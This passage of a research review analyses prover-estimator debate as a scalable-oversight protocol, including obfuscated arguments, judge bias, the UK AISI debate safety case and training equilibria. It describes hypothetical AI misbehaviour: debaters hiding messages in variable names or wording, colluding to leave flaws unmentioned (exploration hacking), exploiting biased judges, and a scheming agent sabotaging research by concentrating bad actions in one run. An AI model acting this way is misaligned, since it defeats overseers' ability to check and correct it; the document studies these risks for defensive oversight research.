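| What the estimator states | A probability for each subclaim, given the earlier answers | A joint distribution over all the answers |
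| Gap in reward between honest and dishonest provers | Of order 1/n | Of order 1/ρ^d |
| Factor in the estimator's size that depends on q | 2^(2q) | 2^(3q) |
| General method for building stable arguments | Majority votes over independent evidence | None |

The 2025 gap of 1/n seems to come from how the construction sets the width of the gates. Longer arguments have wider gates but the same depth, d. Each gate has 8/ε inputs and there are n questions at the bottom, so (8/ε)^d is about n. If the reward ratio is also about 8/ε, the first round's reward is roughly 1/n of the last round's.

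The new gap can be larger or smaller than the 2025 figure. With nine subclaims under each claim and ρ = 3, ρ^d is the square root of the number of questions at the bottom. The gap is then of order 1/√n for an argument with n such questions, which is better than the 2025 figure, and of order 1/n² for one with n⁴, which is worse.

Provers can now use conjunctive arguments, which the 2025 definition excluded, at the cost of a high ρ and a very small reward.

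Under the corrected definition, the majority-vote construction raises ρ instead of lowering it. A claim that depends on all nine of its subclaims being true has ρ = 9. The 2025 recipe replaces each subclaim with a majority vote of nine copies, so an estimator can overturn the claim by making five copies fail in any one of the nine votes. If each of the 81 copies has an error of at most ε, the estimator can make the claim wrong with probability 81/5 × ε, which raises ρ to 16.2. For gates with 80 inputs and votes with 33 copies, ρ rises from 80 to about 155, while the 2025 theorem gave 1/2. Even perfectly independent evidence doesn't help, because a dishonest estimator can claim that it all fails together.

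Separate lines of evidence can still make an argument stable if each supports the conclusion directly. For example, a claim that follows from any five of nine indications has ρ = 1.8 when all nine hold. The prover can make an argument more stable by replacing a chain of necessary steps with a vote, but copying each step of the chain makes it less stable.

Correlated evidence is still a risk in such an argument, but the risk lies in the decomposition, which has to return the right answer when all the subclaims have their right answers. If nine studies meet every standard a person can check but share a hidden fault, a rule that trusts their majority gives the wrong answer, and the value of ρ does not reveal the problem.

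Li and colleagues address this by requiring that the rule for combining answers be easy for people to verify. The rule may reject a breakdown that is correct but hard to verify. In their example, each subclaim is that a particular paper is correct and supports the claim. If all the papers share a fault that a person would notice, every subclaim is false and inspecting any one of them exposes the problem, so the danger comes from faults that people don't notice.

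### Which questions have stable arguments?

The 2025 theorem was meant to show that stable arguments exist for a broad class of questions. The July 2026 version gives examples, such as the drug trials, and leaves the general question open. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives a partial answer using a different kind of protocol, in which a single AI system proves its answer without an opponent. The paper constructs such proofs for computations that consult human judgment. One of its two settings covers computations whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human answers are corrupted.

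Li and colleagues show that this kind of robustness implies a form of stability. If a yes-or-no result stays the same when any fraction ε of the answers is corrupted, ρ is at most of order 1/ε. This follows from giving every answer the same weight and scaling the weights so that a fraction ε of the answers weighs 1. Any set of errors that changes the result then weighs at least 1, and all the answers together weigh 1/ε. For the drug that two thirds of studies support, ε is 1/6, so equal weights give an upper limit of 6 for ρ, whose true value is 4.

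This gives a prover a simple way to recognise a stable argument, but not a way to find one. The setting also differs from debate, because the proof system needs the whole computation as an explicit circuit from the start, while a prover in a debate can decide how to break the problem down as she goes.

The other setting in *How to Avoid Debate* concerns human judgments that follow a low-degree polynomial, whose terms each multiply only a limited number of variables. The polynomial has values at the questions people answer and at many points in between. Its values along any one of the vast number of lines through a question determine its value at that question. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, this structure means the verifier needs only one query to the oracle.

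Irving had mentioned a similar trick in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Any yes-or-no problem can be extended to a polynomial in this way, which produces as much independent evidence as anyone wants, and that evidence can be used to make the argument stable. He called this "silly" because the prover wouldn't know the answers to the new questions. That is one reason the protocol also requires that the prover be able to prove the argument. Human judgment poses a further obstacle, since most of the in-between points don't correspond to any question a person could understand. The proof system in *How to Avoid Debate* avoids this obstacle by assuming that the oracle can answer at every point.

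Brown-Cohen and co-authors describe a more optimistic possibility, which they present as a hope. Perhaps the answer to every question that matters depends either precisely on each step, as in mathematics, or on a body of noisy evidence. Debaters could then write the mathematical parts in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. The researchers say that progress depends on working out which problems have stable arguments.

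Some questions may not fit either group. Pfau suggested testing debaters on whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, when the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. A machine could confirm that a proof is valid, but a dishonest debater could offer a valid proof other than the textbook's. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau wrote that it is unclear what independent evidence would look like here.

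## How much of the obfuscated arguments problem does the protocol solve?

In prover-estimator debate, a prover can no longer earn a reward by hiding the flaw in a false argument. But an honest prover still can't win reliably with a true argument that looks the same as an obfuscated one. The researchers who discussed Brown-Cohen and Irving's forum post in June 2025 largely accepted both points but disagreed about which one was the obfuscated arguments problem.

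Brown-Cohen and Irving described their protocol as robust to the problem, but said their paper did not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Beth Barnes, who with Christiano had set out the problem in 2020, replied that she was impressed by the formal work but didn't think it should be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscation threatens methods that break questions into parts. She later said she didn't think the protocol solved the examples from 2020.

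Barnes also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading, and believed the authors would change it in the next version. The July 2026 version keeps the title. Brown-Cohen and co-authors write in that version's abstract that they "mitigate" the problem, and in its discussion section that their protocols "circumvent" it.

Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment. Jacob Pfau asked Barnes to explain it, and suggested she might already have known that obfuscation could only threaten completeness. He thought most people who knew about the problem had not realised this, so the new result should change their views significantly. Barnes confirmed that she had always seen it as a completeness problem. The 2020 post was about how to tell certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be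 obfuscated, so the post did not claim that soundness was unachievable.

A judge can avoid rewarding lies by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then never reward a true answer that depends on such an argument. The protocol's value therefore depends on which true arguments it accepts. On that measure, it is a modest improvement on the 2020 work of Barnes and Christiano, who already accepted arguments that were small or robust. They also concluded that debaters with limited computation could establish only answers they had enough computation to verify. The protocol's guarantees cover questions whose proofs are short enough to write out. For very stable arguments, Brown-Cohen and co-authors claim a polynomial saving over writing out the whole proof.

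Pfau's side of the dispute is stronger on training. In ordinary recursive debate, a prover who falsely calls a number prime wins almost every time, so training would teach it to lie. Under the new rules, that prover gains nothing on average against a suitable estimator. The remaining problem is that a prover also gains almost nothing from some true answers.

That failure matters for plans that rely on debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published in May 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Irving then worked, lists what debate would need in order to reward the behaviour developers intend. The list includes a "solution to obfuscated arguments", good human input, and guarantees about how well training explores possible strategies. The new protocol supplies part of the solution to obfuscated arguments, but its rewards barely distinguish a true answer from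 a false one when the true answer has only unstable support.

### A number that really is prime

The factoring example when x is prime illustrates Barnes's objection. The prover learns that x is prime by running a fast primality test. She then makes the same argument as the liar, dividing the possible factors into nine intervals and claiming that none of them contains a factor. She can correctly answer every question about these intervals, at every level, because the answer is always that there is no factor. The argument is therefore provable by the prover for this number. But it depends on all nine subclaims, so ρ is 9, the number of subclaims.

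Suppose developers set ρ to 3 and the debate has four levels. The estimator can also run the primality test, so he knows that x is prime. If he says so, the prover receives 1/243, or about 0.0041. He does better by first giving a probability of 0 that x is prime, then saying that exactly one interval contains a factor and that each interval is equally likely to contain it. An honest estimator would give these same probabilities if x were composite.

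| When the prover says "x is prime" | x is prime | x is the product of two primes |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator's opening probability | 0, which is a lie | 0, which is correct |
| His probability for the chosen interval claim, level by level | 8/9, 80/81, 728/729, 6,560/6,561 | the same |
| Person's verdict on the last claim | always true | true 6,560 times in 6,561 |
| Prover's average payoff | 0.00015 | 0 |

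The lie reduces the honest prover's payoff to 1/27 of what it would have been. She still does better than a dishonest prover, but by only 1/6,561. This is also the chance that a random search through the intervals finds a hidden factor, so for this argument the protocol is no more informative than ordinary recursive debate with random choices.

Setting ρ to 9 would make honesty the estimator's best strategy again, but the prover's guaranteed payoff would be only 1/59,049. For a 2,048-bit prime, the search would take about 1,024 halvings, with ρ = 2 at each, so the guaranteed payoff would be about 1/2^1025, which no training run could detect.

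As with a composite number, the prover could instead write out a record of an exact primality test. But a model may know many other things through a learned shortcut that has no short written record. If the model's only argument for such an answer has many steps that must all hold, it is in the same position as the prover with the intervals.

### Recognising debaters who would find the flaw

Barnes described a kind of protocol that might help. It would accept a large and unstable argument if the debaters could easily tell which branch contained any flaw. They could do this when the argument follows their own understanding of the subject. Her example is a proof, made up of lemmas, that a primality test works. A debater with the right mathematical concepts can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is correct, but no known concept lets a debater do the same for the intervals in the factoring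 example.

By this standard, the interval argument fails even when x is prime. The prover knows that no interval contains a factor only because she knows that x is prime. If x were composite, the primality test would tell her that a factor existed but not where. Requiring the prover to be able to answer every subclaim doesn't test for this, because the requirement concerns the actual number and not what she would know if x were composite. The planted problems the designers proposed in 2024 come closer, since they test whether a debater can find a flaw someone deliberately inserted.

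A debater who could find any flaw may still be unable to convince the judge of it. A reader of the 2020 post suggested a second debate about whether the opponent's argument was suspicious. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but that the reasons for suspicion might be hard to defend. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may sense that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean. That sense comes from patterns in past experience, so it may be hard to defend in a debate, which examines reasoning step by step.

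Barnes and Christiano thought this kind of knowledge was common. In their view, experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer, but they are much less often able to support that confidence, in a reasonable time, with a written argument that a layperson can check at every step. To write such an argument, they may have to leave out the intuitions that led them to the answer, so the argument's structure no longer matches their own understanding.

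The lower bound that Li and colleagues proved in 2026 may not rule out a protocol of the kind Barnes describes, because a debater who can settle a whole lemma at once has a source of information that their theorem excludes. But Barnes did not expect such a protocol to reveal everything a model knows, because a model may know some things that no argument people can understand would show.

### Which true claims have stable arguments?

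In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Thomas Kwa asked for an example of a claim without a stable argument. Barnes replied that an argument has to be both stable and compact, and that the two trade off. The important question is how quickly the debate produces evidence about which side is dishonest, which the July 2026 version measures with ρ^d, where d is the number of levels in the argument. A two-level argument in which all nine subclaims must hold has ρ = 9, so ρ^d is 9² = 81. A four-level argument decided by six-to-three votes has ρ = 3, so ρ^d is 3⁴, which is also 81, even though this argument has 6,561 questions at the bottom level and the two-level argument has only 81.

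Brown-Cohen and co-authors expect ρ to be small when many uncertain pieces of evidence settle a question, as in empirical science or legal arguments. But its size depends on how one-sided the evidence is. If a share s of a large body of studies supports a claim and the majority decides, ρ is about s/(s − 1/2).

| Share of studies in favour | ρ |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 90% | 2.25 |
| 67% | 4 |
| 60% | 6 |
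| 55% | 11 |
| 51% | 51 |

Having many studies therefore doesn't make an argument stable if they are almost evenly divided. A single vote over hundreds of studies is also impractical, because the bound on the estimator's size grows exponentially with the number of subclaims. The prover has to split the studies into small groups that vote separately, which can make the argument less stable. If two thirds of all studies favour a drug and the groups of nine are random, about 31% of the groups split five to four, in either direction. Each of those groups has ρ = 5, compared with ρ = 4 for a single vote over all the studies.

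The prover could avoid narrow votes by choosing the groups herself, but allowing this would help dishonest provers. With nine groups of nine studies, a claim wins if five groups support it by five votes to four. That takes only 25 of the 81 studies, or 31%, so a dishonest prover could present a minority of the evidence as a majority.

Another commenter's example of instability was the question of whether the largest human is male. The answer depends on how often a random man is larger than a random woman. Suppose there are four billion men and four billion women, and that sizes in both groups follow normal curves of equal width. If a random man is larger 50% of the time, the largest person is equally likely to be a man or a woman. At 60%, the largest person is a man about 91% of the time, and at 40%, only about 9%. Near 50%, a one-point error in the estimate changes the answer by more than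 five percentage points.

In the actual human population, men are larger by a wide enough margin that small errors would not change the answer. The prover could also skip the statistics and present records of the largest known people. The example shows that stability depends on how close a question is to the point where its answer would change, and that a poor choice of argument can make a simple question look unstable.

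Claims that something is absent, such as a fault in a program, are harder to support because they have to hold in every case. Many safety questions are of this kind, such as whether a program is free of backdoors or whether every step of a plan avoids serious harm.

Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a proposed software change that puts all of the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but neither the reviewer nor the coder knows where they are. An estimator can reasonably doubt it, and most developers would want it rejected. The protocol may also reject a giant function that is correct, unless the prover can support it with enough reliable tests. This would encourage coders to write programs that are easy to test, which is useful when such a program is possible but doesn't help when the problem itself has no tidy solution.

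### Leaving the proofs to a computer

Mathematical proofs are the clearest case of true arguments that the protocol handles badly, since one false step can invalidate the whole proof. As Barnes and Christiano noted, people have believed incorrect proofs for years. Brown-Cohen and co-authors therefore suggest checking mathematical subclaims with Lean.

This would work well for the true prime. The prover would write a formal proof that x is prime, and a computer would check every step. The estimator could not spread doubt over steps that a machine had verified, so the number of steps would no longer matter. Only the result would enter the rest of the debate. But the prover would have to write out the complete proof, so she would lose the main advantage of recursive debate for this part of the argument.

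The proposal assumes that every relevant question rests either on precise proof or on noisy evidence. The physics debates from 2020 are hard to place in either class. The honest arguments in those debates had many steps, most of which had to hold, but the steps were in ordinary language.

Lean could check the algebra in such an argument, but not whether the equations describe the iceberg in the question or include every force acting on it. Similarly, a machine can prove that a function returns a certain value under stated assumptions, but a person or a measurement has to confirm which version of a library the production system runs.

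An argument that mixes the two kinds of claim may still be manageable if only a few claims must all be true. Suppose a conclusion needs three findings, and a unanimous vote of nine studies supports each finding. The top level has ρ = 3 and the votes have ρ = 1.8. The protocol uses one value of ρ for all levels, so developers would set it to 3, and over two levels ρ^d would be 9. That is less than the 27 studies at the bottom, so the protocol gives a stronger signal than checking one study at random. If the conclusion needed nine findings, ρ^d would be 81, equal to the number of studies, and the advantage would disappear.

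### How often does obfuscation happen?

Barnes's other hope was that obfuscated arguments rarely cause trouble in practice, perhaps because they are hard to construct for an arbitrary claim. She thought it plausible that her 2020 recipe would fail under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. The recipe works only if the opponent can't settle the subclaims it uses, and an opponent with well-organised knowledge might settle most of them at once.

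Obfuscation would also matter less if debaters could usually find a compact and stable argument for whatever they knew. Barnes thought counterexamples were easy to find and cited one from Christiano, unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate between languages without seeing matching texts. The model's evidence that a translation is right may be slight regularities across an enormous amount of text, and there would be no short way to show this to someone who speaks only one of the languages.

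She allowed that such cases might be rare. The honest debaters in her experiments might also have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. If so, the physics results would overstate the problem. Brown-Cohen and co-authors find the same experiments more worrying. Because obfuscation emerged without anyone planning it, they suggest that debates in some settings are likely to drift towards it.

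Later experiments have done little to settle the matter. In his reply to Barnes, Irving said that studies of scalable oversight since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect obfuscation. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reviews several earlier debate systems built with language models and finds that none had addressed the problem. Its own experiment trains models with the prover-estimator protocol but does not measure how often obfuscation occurs. The experiment uses multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words, and Guan and Hou assume that anyone with basic reading skills could answer them. Because a person could read the whole passage, a debater has much less room to hide a flaw than in an argument too large for anyone to check.

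Barnes and Irving agreed that part of the difficulty was choosing how to measure success. Many studies test whether debate improves on a baseline by a statistically significant margin. This takes a large number of examples, which limits the resources for each one and keeps it shallow. A study could also pass this test while missing the problem. If debate raised judges' accuracy from 60% to 80%, the gain would be clear even if dishonest debaters had won half of the remaining 20% through obfuscation. Barnes preferred experiments in which informed, well-trained judges engage deeply with each debate and must reach the right answer with very high reliability.

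Irving said that his group hoped to run more debates with human participants and to build datasets that probe for obfuscated arguments. Pfau meant his textbook questions, which he called "proof advice" problems, for such a dataset. The textbook supplies the right answer to each question, so researchers could count how often an honest debater who has seen the proof still fails to convince a judge who has not. Pfau saw the questions as a stand-in for research advice in general, such as what experiment to run next. He expected language models to apply much of what they learn on checkable problems to these looser questions. He thought the practical value of debate depends on the resources needed to make that transfer more reliable.

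## What does the protocol assume about the debaters and the human judge?

The guarantees depend on the participants as well as on the stability of the arguments. The estimator must be able to draw on whatever the prover knows, people must answer the bottom-level questions correctly, and the prover's subclaims must convey nothing beyond their content. The proofs assume these three conditions, and developers would have to find their own ways to meet them in practice.

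### An estimator who knows less than the prover

In the factoring example, the estimator could safely spread his doubt over nine intervals because the prover didn't know which one contained the factor either. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's forum post asked what happens when the prover does know.

Suppose x is the product of two primes, the debate has four levels with ρ = 3, and the prover is a stronger model that can factor x. She falsely answers that x is prime. The estimator starts at 0 and then divides his doubt evenly, as before. At every level, she picks the interval that contains the factor and says his estimate is about right. In the last round, his estimate is 6,560/6,561, and she says it is too high. The human judge sees that the final number divides x, so she scores almost 1.

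That is about 243 times what an honest prover is sure of earning with a stable argument. The human judge has just seen proof that this prover's answer was false, but the rules reward the prover for finding errors in the estimator's probabilities. She lost only the initial reward of 1/243 for answering falsely, so we can no longer tell from her payoff whether she told the truth.

Irving replied that the theory gives both debaters the same set of heuristics, which in practice means using the same model or similar ones for both roles. The estimator in the proof can call the prover's strategy, so it could find out which interval the prover would pick. A trained estimator needs some substitute for this. Irving suggested letting it attend to the prover's reasoning or context, and thought the prover couldn't then hide things from a similar model. He accepted that this fails if the prover is stronger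 or very different, because it could steer through an argument in ways the estimator can't defend against.

Similarity seems the more important of the two measures. Reading the prover's reasoning helps if she writes the factor down. If she recognises the right interval through a learned pattern she never puts into words, her written reasoning won't reveal it, but a copy of the same model might recognise the interval too.

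Li and colleagues' 2026 protocol doesn't need this assumption, because its second debater picks subclaims at random. On every individual question, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. But the debate still ends with a person's verdict, which the theory treats as correct.

### A judge who can be swayed by wording

Charlie Steiner, another commenter on the forum post, asked what happens if people have a systematic bias, such as believing claims that sound positive and doubting those that sound negative. The prover writes the subclaims and picks which one to debate, so she can exploit such a bias.

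In the example of the nine speed tests, suppose the judge accepts "the new version shines on test 1" and rejects "the old version falls badly behind on test 1", whatever the timings. Both sentences mean that the new version is faster. If the estimator's opening estimate is below 1/2, the prover says it is too low and words all nine subclaims like the first sentence. If it is above 1/2, she says it is too high and words them like the second.

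Steiner considered whether the estimator could defend himself by predicting the judge's verdicts. Faced with the cheerful wording, the estimator would give every subclaim a probability of 1. Those probabilities imply that the main claim is certain, which contradicts his opening estimate, so the prover is rewarded for the inconsistency. If he relies on the timings instead, he risks disagreeing with the judge in the last round, where penalties for errors are three times as large.

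With one level and ρ = 3, the estimator does best to open with 1/2 and then predict the judge. The prover earns 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 in round 1 and an average of 1/18 at the start, for a total of 2/9, whether she answers yes or no. This is twice what an honest prover gets from an honest estimator.

The theorems define the correct answer by what people would accept if they judged the whole proof, so they don't cover systematic errors in human judgment. If people always make the same mistake, the protocol can reward the wrong answer even when it works as designed. If their verdicts depend on the wording, people can accept a proof for yes and another for no, and the question then falls outside the class the theorems apply to.

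In his reply, Irving described debate as a way to speed up a very large computation in which people would judge every branch of the argument. The safety of debate depends on whether that full computation would be safe, even with small errors, and on whether debate training gives a result close to that of the full computation. Biased judges can make the full computation unsafe, and then even a perfect debate protocol would reproduce an unsafe result. Irving called this a big issue and was particularly concerned about plans to automate safety research, because people like to be optimistic that new safety schemes will work.

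Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research contains many tasks with no clear criteria for success, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Training makes this problem worse because it removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they are least likely to catch.

Earlier successes with human judges may also be a poor guide to how judges will do with stronger models. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed work in which simple oversight methods had seemed effective. They found that the human judges probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

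### Letting a debater overrule some human answers

A protocol might tolerate some human error if the errors are rare, even when nobody knows where they are. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of some distribution of questions. He lets the debater who attacks a claim overrule human answers by choosing a rule that rejects at most a fraction ε of the distribution. Whenever the debate reaches a rejected question, that debater writes the answer.

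If ε is 1%, for example, the attacker could reject every cheerfully worded question, provided they make up at most 1% of the total. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the defender wins exactly when her argument holds no matter which fraction ε of the answers are wrong. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) requires similar robustness of computations that consult people.

It matters which distribution of questions the judges are assumed to answer accurately. If people are wrong on 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, trained debaters may steer every debate into that 1%, so the judges could be wrong every time even though the assumption is true. Developers can observe the questions that trained debaters produce, so they could measure errors on those instead. They would still have to assume that people answer most of those questions correctly.

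A rejection rule that covers every possible question is too large to write out, so Irving proposes storing it as a copy of the attacking debater, which he calls Cliff. The copy is made after the debaters see the question but before they start to argue. Whenever the debate reaches a human question, Cliff decides whether to reject it and is then reset so that it can't adapt to the debate. Cliff is also tested on random questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. This requires Cliff to have worked out a good rule in advance, which is difficult. Irving considered building the rule gradually as the debate proceeds, but different branches can lead to the same human questions, and he didn't know how to divide the rejections among the branches.

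Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε without correct answers to compare against. He also gave an analogy in which an oracle that knows which programs eventually stop replaces the human judge, and the debate is about one particular program. The attacker needs to overrule the oracle only on the few questions that bear on that program, a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so an honest defender who has no other proof can't win. Dai assumed that the attacker picks his rule after seeing the question, as in the version with Cliff.

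Irving answered only the point about measurement. He said developers could sometimes estimate the error rate using better answers from larger teams with more time and expertise. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it a little. He admitted that the second option "isn't amazing". It would show how many errors the system can tolerate and still be useful, but not how many errors people make.

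Another reader, Roger Dearnaley, objected that a single error rate can't describe the structure of human mistakes. Tiredness may produce roughly random errors, while manipulation pushes answers in a chosen direction. The worst-case form of Irving's assumption covers directed errors too, but only while the error rate stays below ε. A prover that learns during training to manipulate people could raise that rate.

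### Free choices that carry a message

A reward for correct answers doesn't control which correct answer a model picks. Jacob Pfau and Irving (2025) examine this freedom in *Unexploitable search*. In their example, a model always gives researchers sound advice on which experiments to run, but consistently fails to mention problems they have overlooked. A coding model could similarly use variable names, comments and spacing to leave information for a later copy of itself.

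A prover has this kind of freedom each time it splits a claim. If eight ways of splitting the claim would earn the same reward, the choice among them can carry three bits of information. A thousand such choices can carry 3,000 bits, enough for a message of 375 characters.

Hidden signals could also undermine the protocol's rules. In the last round, the prover should see only the question and the position of the piece of proof she must supply. That position is a number in the formal model, but in ordinary language it might be a sentence she wrote earlier. She could write "line 40" when she wants the answer 17 and "line forty" when she wants 19. Her answers would then depend on the debate, and the soundness proof holds only if they don't.

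Pfau and Irving propose a game that makes the model vary its choices:

1. The opponent secretly chooses a test that labels some outputs as bad.
2. The model produces an output.
3. If the test doesn't label it as bad, the model wins.
4. If it does, the opponent wins only if he can produce an output of similar quality that passes the test.

Suppose eight programs pass every visible check and four of them contain a backdoor. A model that always submits the same program loses once the opponent learns to label that one as bad. If the model picks evenly at random among the eight, half of the programs it submits are safe. The opponent does best to label seven as bad and offer the eighth, but it can't predict the model's pick, so the model still wins one time in eight. For this to work in general, every bad output must have a good one near it that scores about as well.

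Simply rewarding randomness is less effective, because a model could earn the reward by changing variable names while keeping the same backdoor. Pfau and Irving therefore suggested limiting the opponent to tests that a short prompt can describe. They didn't know whether the game would still work when both players have limited computing power, and noted that players with the same harmful goal might cooperate.

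One commenter thought the game could make a safe model worse. The opponent could reverse a good test for harm so that it labels all safe outputs as bad, which would give the model a reason to be harmful half the time. A respondent said that most tests would concern harmless features, such as whether a proposal draws on a particular paper. The respondent conceded that the game would need much stronger assumptions where even one backdoor is too many, and doubted that those assumptions would hold.

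The commenter preferred to penalise a model for moving too far from what a skilled person would write. That would directly discourage strange choices, but it needs a steady supply of human examples and could keep the model's ability near human level.

Neither of the 2025 proposals has become part of the protocol. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and co-authors cited both proposals but still listed systematic human error and hidden information as areas for improvement.

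### What the protocol contributes to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In 2025, UK AISI sketched one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and does as much as a human would in one to two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the data centre is then reset.

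M is UK AISI's name for the full computation that debate is meant to speed up, in which simulated human judges decide every branch of every possible argument. Because developers can't check directly whether the agent's answers are true, they would argue that debate gives nearly the same answers as M and that M's answers are mostly true. Prover-estimator debate supports only the first claim, so the second needs other evidence.

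| What the developer must show | What the protocol contributes |
|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can play the game well | A bound on the estimator's size relative to the prover's |
| Training finds such debaters | Nothing |
| Debate gives nearly the same answers as M | The two guarantees, if the prover has stable arguments that she can prove |
| M's answers are mostly true | Nothing |
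| The error rate stays low after deployment | Nothing |
| A small number of errors can't cause a disaster | Nothing |

Even the supported claim doesn't fit the protocol perfectly. UK AISI describes the protocol as returning no answer when an argument is unstable, but under the July 2026 rules the prover always answers yes or no, and the only warning is a low average payoff. A developer who wanted the system to withhold doubtful answers would have to add that feature.

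Training could fail because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, two debaters might both leave a flaw unmentioned. Using the same model in both roles, as Irving recommends, could make such cooperation easier. UK AISI answers that a debater who stays silent gives up a reward, so developers could look for rewards that the debaters are missing. They could, for instance, keep training the estimator while holding the prover fixed. If the prover's reward barely falls, the estimator was probably not holding back much.

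UK AISI acknowledges that nobody knows how to guarantee this. A commenter argued that a full guarantee would be almost as hard as alignment. A model might know a password that people could check but never guess, and ordinary trial and error would not reveal that the model was withholding it.

To show that M's answers are true, developers would need evidence that people judge the bottom-level questions well and that a simulated judge reproduces their judgments. They could test people on mathematics, where the right answers are known, but good results there might not carry over to less well-defined questions. The simulation may also respond to arguments differently than people do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models, on scientific and technological discoveries.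 The contrast in its title is a reason not to assume that a weaker model can replace human judges.

M could also accept a false argument whose individual parts all look correct. A debater might change the meaning of a term between subclaims, as in the iceberg debates of 2019. UK AISI notes that cross-examination guards against this and that prover-estimator debate does not.

After deployment, the agent would meet new kinds of questions, or might behave differently once it could tell that training had ended. UK AISI plans to keep debating the agent's answers and actions and to retrain it regularly. This can correct a growing error rate, but only after some errors have happened, so the plan works only if a single bad decision can do little damage and the agent makes few decisions between rounds of training. The sketch leaves out questions of value and assumes the agent is not extremely superhuman.

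Another reason for this limit is that the soundness guarantee covers only average behaviour. Suppose the agent takes 100 actions in each run, 1% of its actions are bad on average, and sabotage needs ten bad actions in the same run. If the errors were independent, sabotage would happen in about one run in 13 million. But a scheming agent could behave perfectly in nine runs and take ten bad actions in the tenth, with the same average error rate. UK AISI therefore also relies on other defences, such as resetting the data centre and accepting a paper only if it passes several separate debates.

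Bowkis and colleagues, who include three of the sketch's four authors, have since warned that debate may fail on loosely defined tasks because it has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same errors. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for justifying a system after developers have built it, whereas engineers in established safety-critical industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

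For settings where one mistake could be disastrous, UK AISI suggests having the agent propose many actions and debating them before it carries any out. This would lower the risk from each decision, but developers would also need evidence that the agent wasn't behaving well only during training. UK AISI has only early ideas about how to get that evidence.

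## What happens when models are trained with the protocol?

The soundness and completeness guarantees apply to debaters who already play well, so developers would have to train them to do so. Brown-Cohen and co-authors combine the two guarantees into a theorem about where successful training should end. The theorem concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other, the follower, plays the best response to it. The prover leads in prover-estimator debate, so it commits to the strategy that earns it the most against the estimator's best responses.

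### The predicted equilibrium

Real training never reaches an exact equilibrium, so the theorem allows each player to fall short of the best choice by an amount α below ε/ρ^(d+1), where ε is the small allowed rate of error. The decomposition must also be stable and provable by the prover, and each condition may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions. In every approximate equilibrium of this kind, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε.

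With ε = 0.01, ρ = 3 and three levels, she is right on more than 95% of questions. This requires the tolerance α to be below 0.01/81 (about 0.00012) and each condition to fail on at most one question in 8,100.

The figure of 5ε is the sum of several small allowances. We measure payoffs in units of 1/ρ^(d+1), so an honest prover with a suitable argument is guaranteed an average payoff of 1. We write γ for the fraction of questions that the prover answers wrongly in the equilibrium.

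1. An honest strategy would earn at least 1 − 2ε, after an allowance for questions without a suitable argument.
2. Some estimator can hold the actual prover to 1 − γ + ε.
3. The estimator she faces may do slightly worse than that one, so she may earn up to 1 − γ + 2ε.
4. Her strategy can earn at most ε less than the honest one, so 1 − 2ε is no more than 1 − γ + 3ε.

Therefore, γ is at most 5ε. This bound holds in every approximate equilibrium, so there is no dishonest one for training to settle in. Training could still stall at a point that is not an equilibrium.

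The prover has to commit to her strategy first because only she has one that works against any opponent. An honest prover with a suitable argument earns her guaranteed payoff whatever the estimator does, so she loses nothing by committing first. The estimator in the soundness proof is tailored to one particular prover, so his strategy has to be chosen after hers.

Brown-Cohen and co-authors recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover. The prover then learns from debates in which the estimator is already close to his best response. In the factoring case with nine intervals of equal length, for example, a prover who falsely says that x is prime can gain 1/9 from an estimator who has not yet learned that the factor always lies in the last three. With one level and ρ = 3, an honest prover is guaranteed the same amount. If the lying prover updated her strategy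 at this point, training would reinforce a lie as strongly as the truth. After a few more updates, the estimator might learn that the first interval never contains the factor, and the prover's gain would disappear before she learned from it.

Developers could then use the prover's average payoff to judge whether training had worked, but they would have to measure it very precisely. With the same ε, ρ and three levels, an honest prover with suitable arguments earns at least 0.0123. A good estimator can limit a prover that is right 95% of the time to 0.0119. If payoffs had a standard deviation of 0.1 across debates, the average of 40,000 debates would still have a standard error as large as that difference.

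### Advice for experiments

Brown-Cohen and Irving thought following the protocol exactly might be too restrictive for a working training method. They and their co-authors instead identify the features that experiments should keep.

First, the debaters have unequal roles. In much of the earlier work, the two debaters did the same job and differed only in who spoke first. Brown-Cohen and co-authors want one debater to propose a solution and defend it with evidence, while the other looks for flaws and judges how plausible the evidence is. This split also suits open-ended tasks, where someone has to produce a solution before anyone can debate it.

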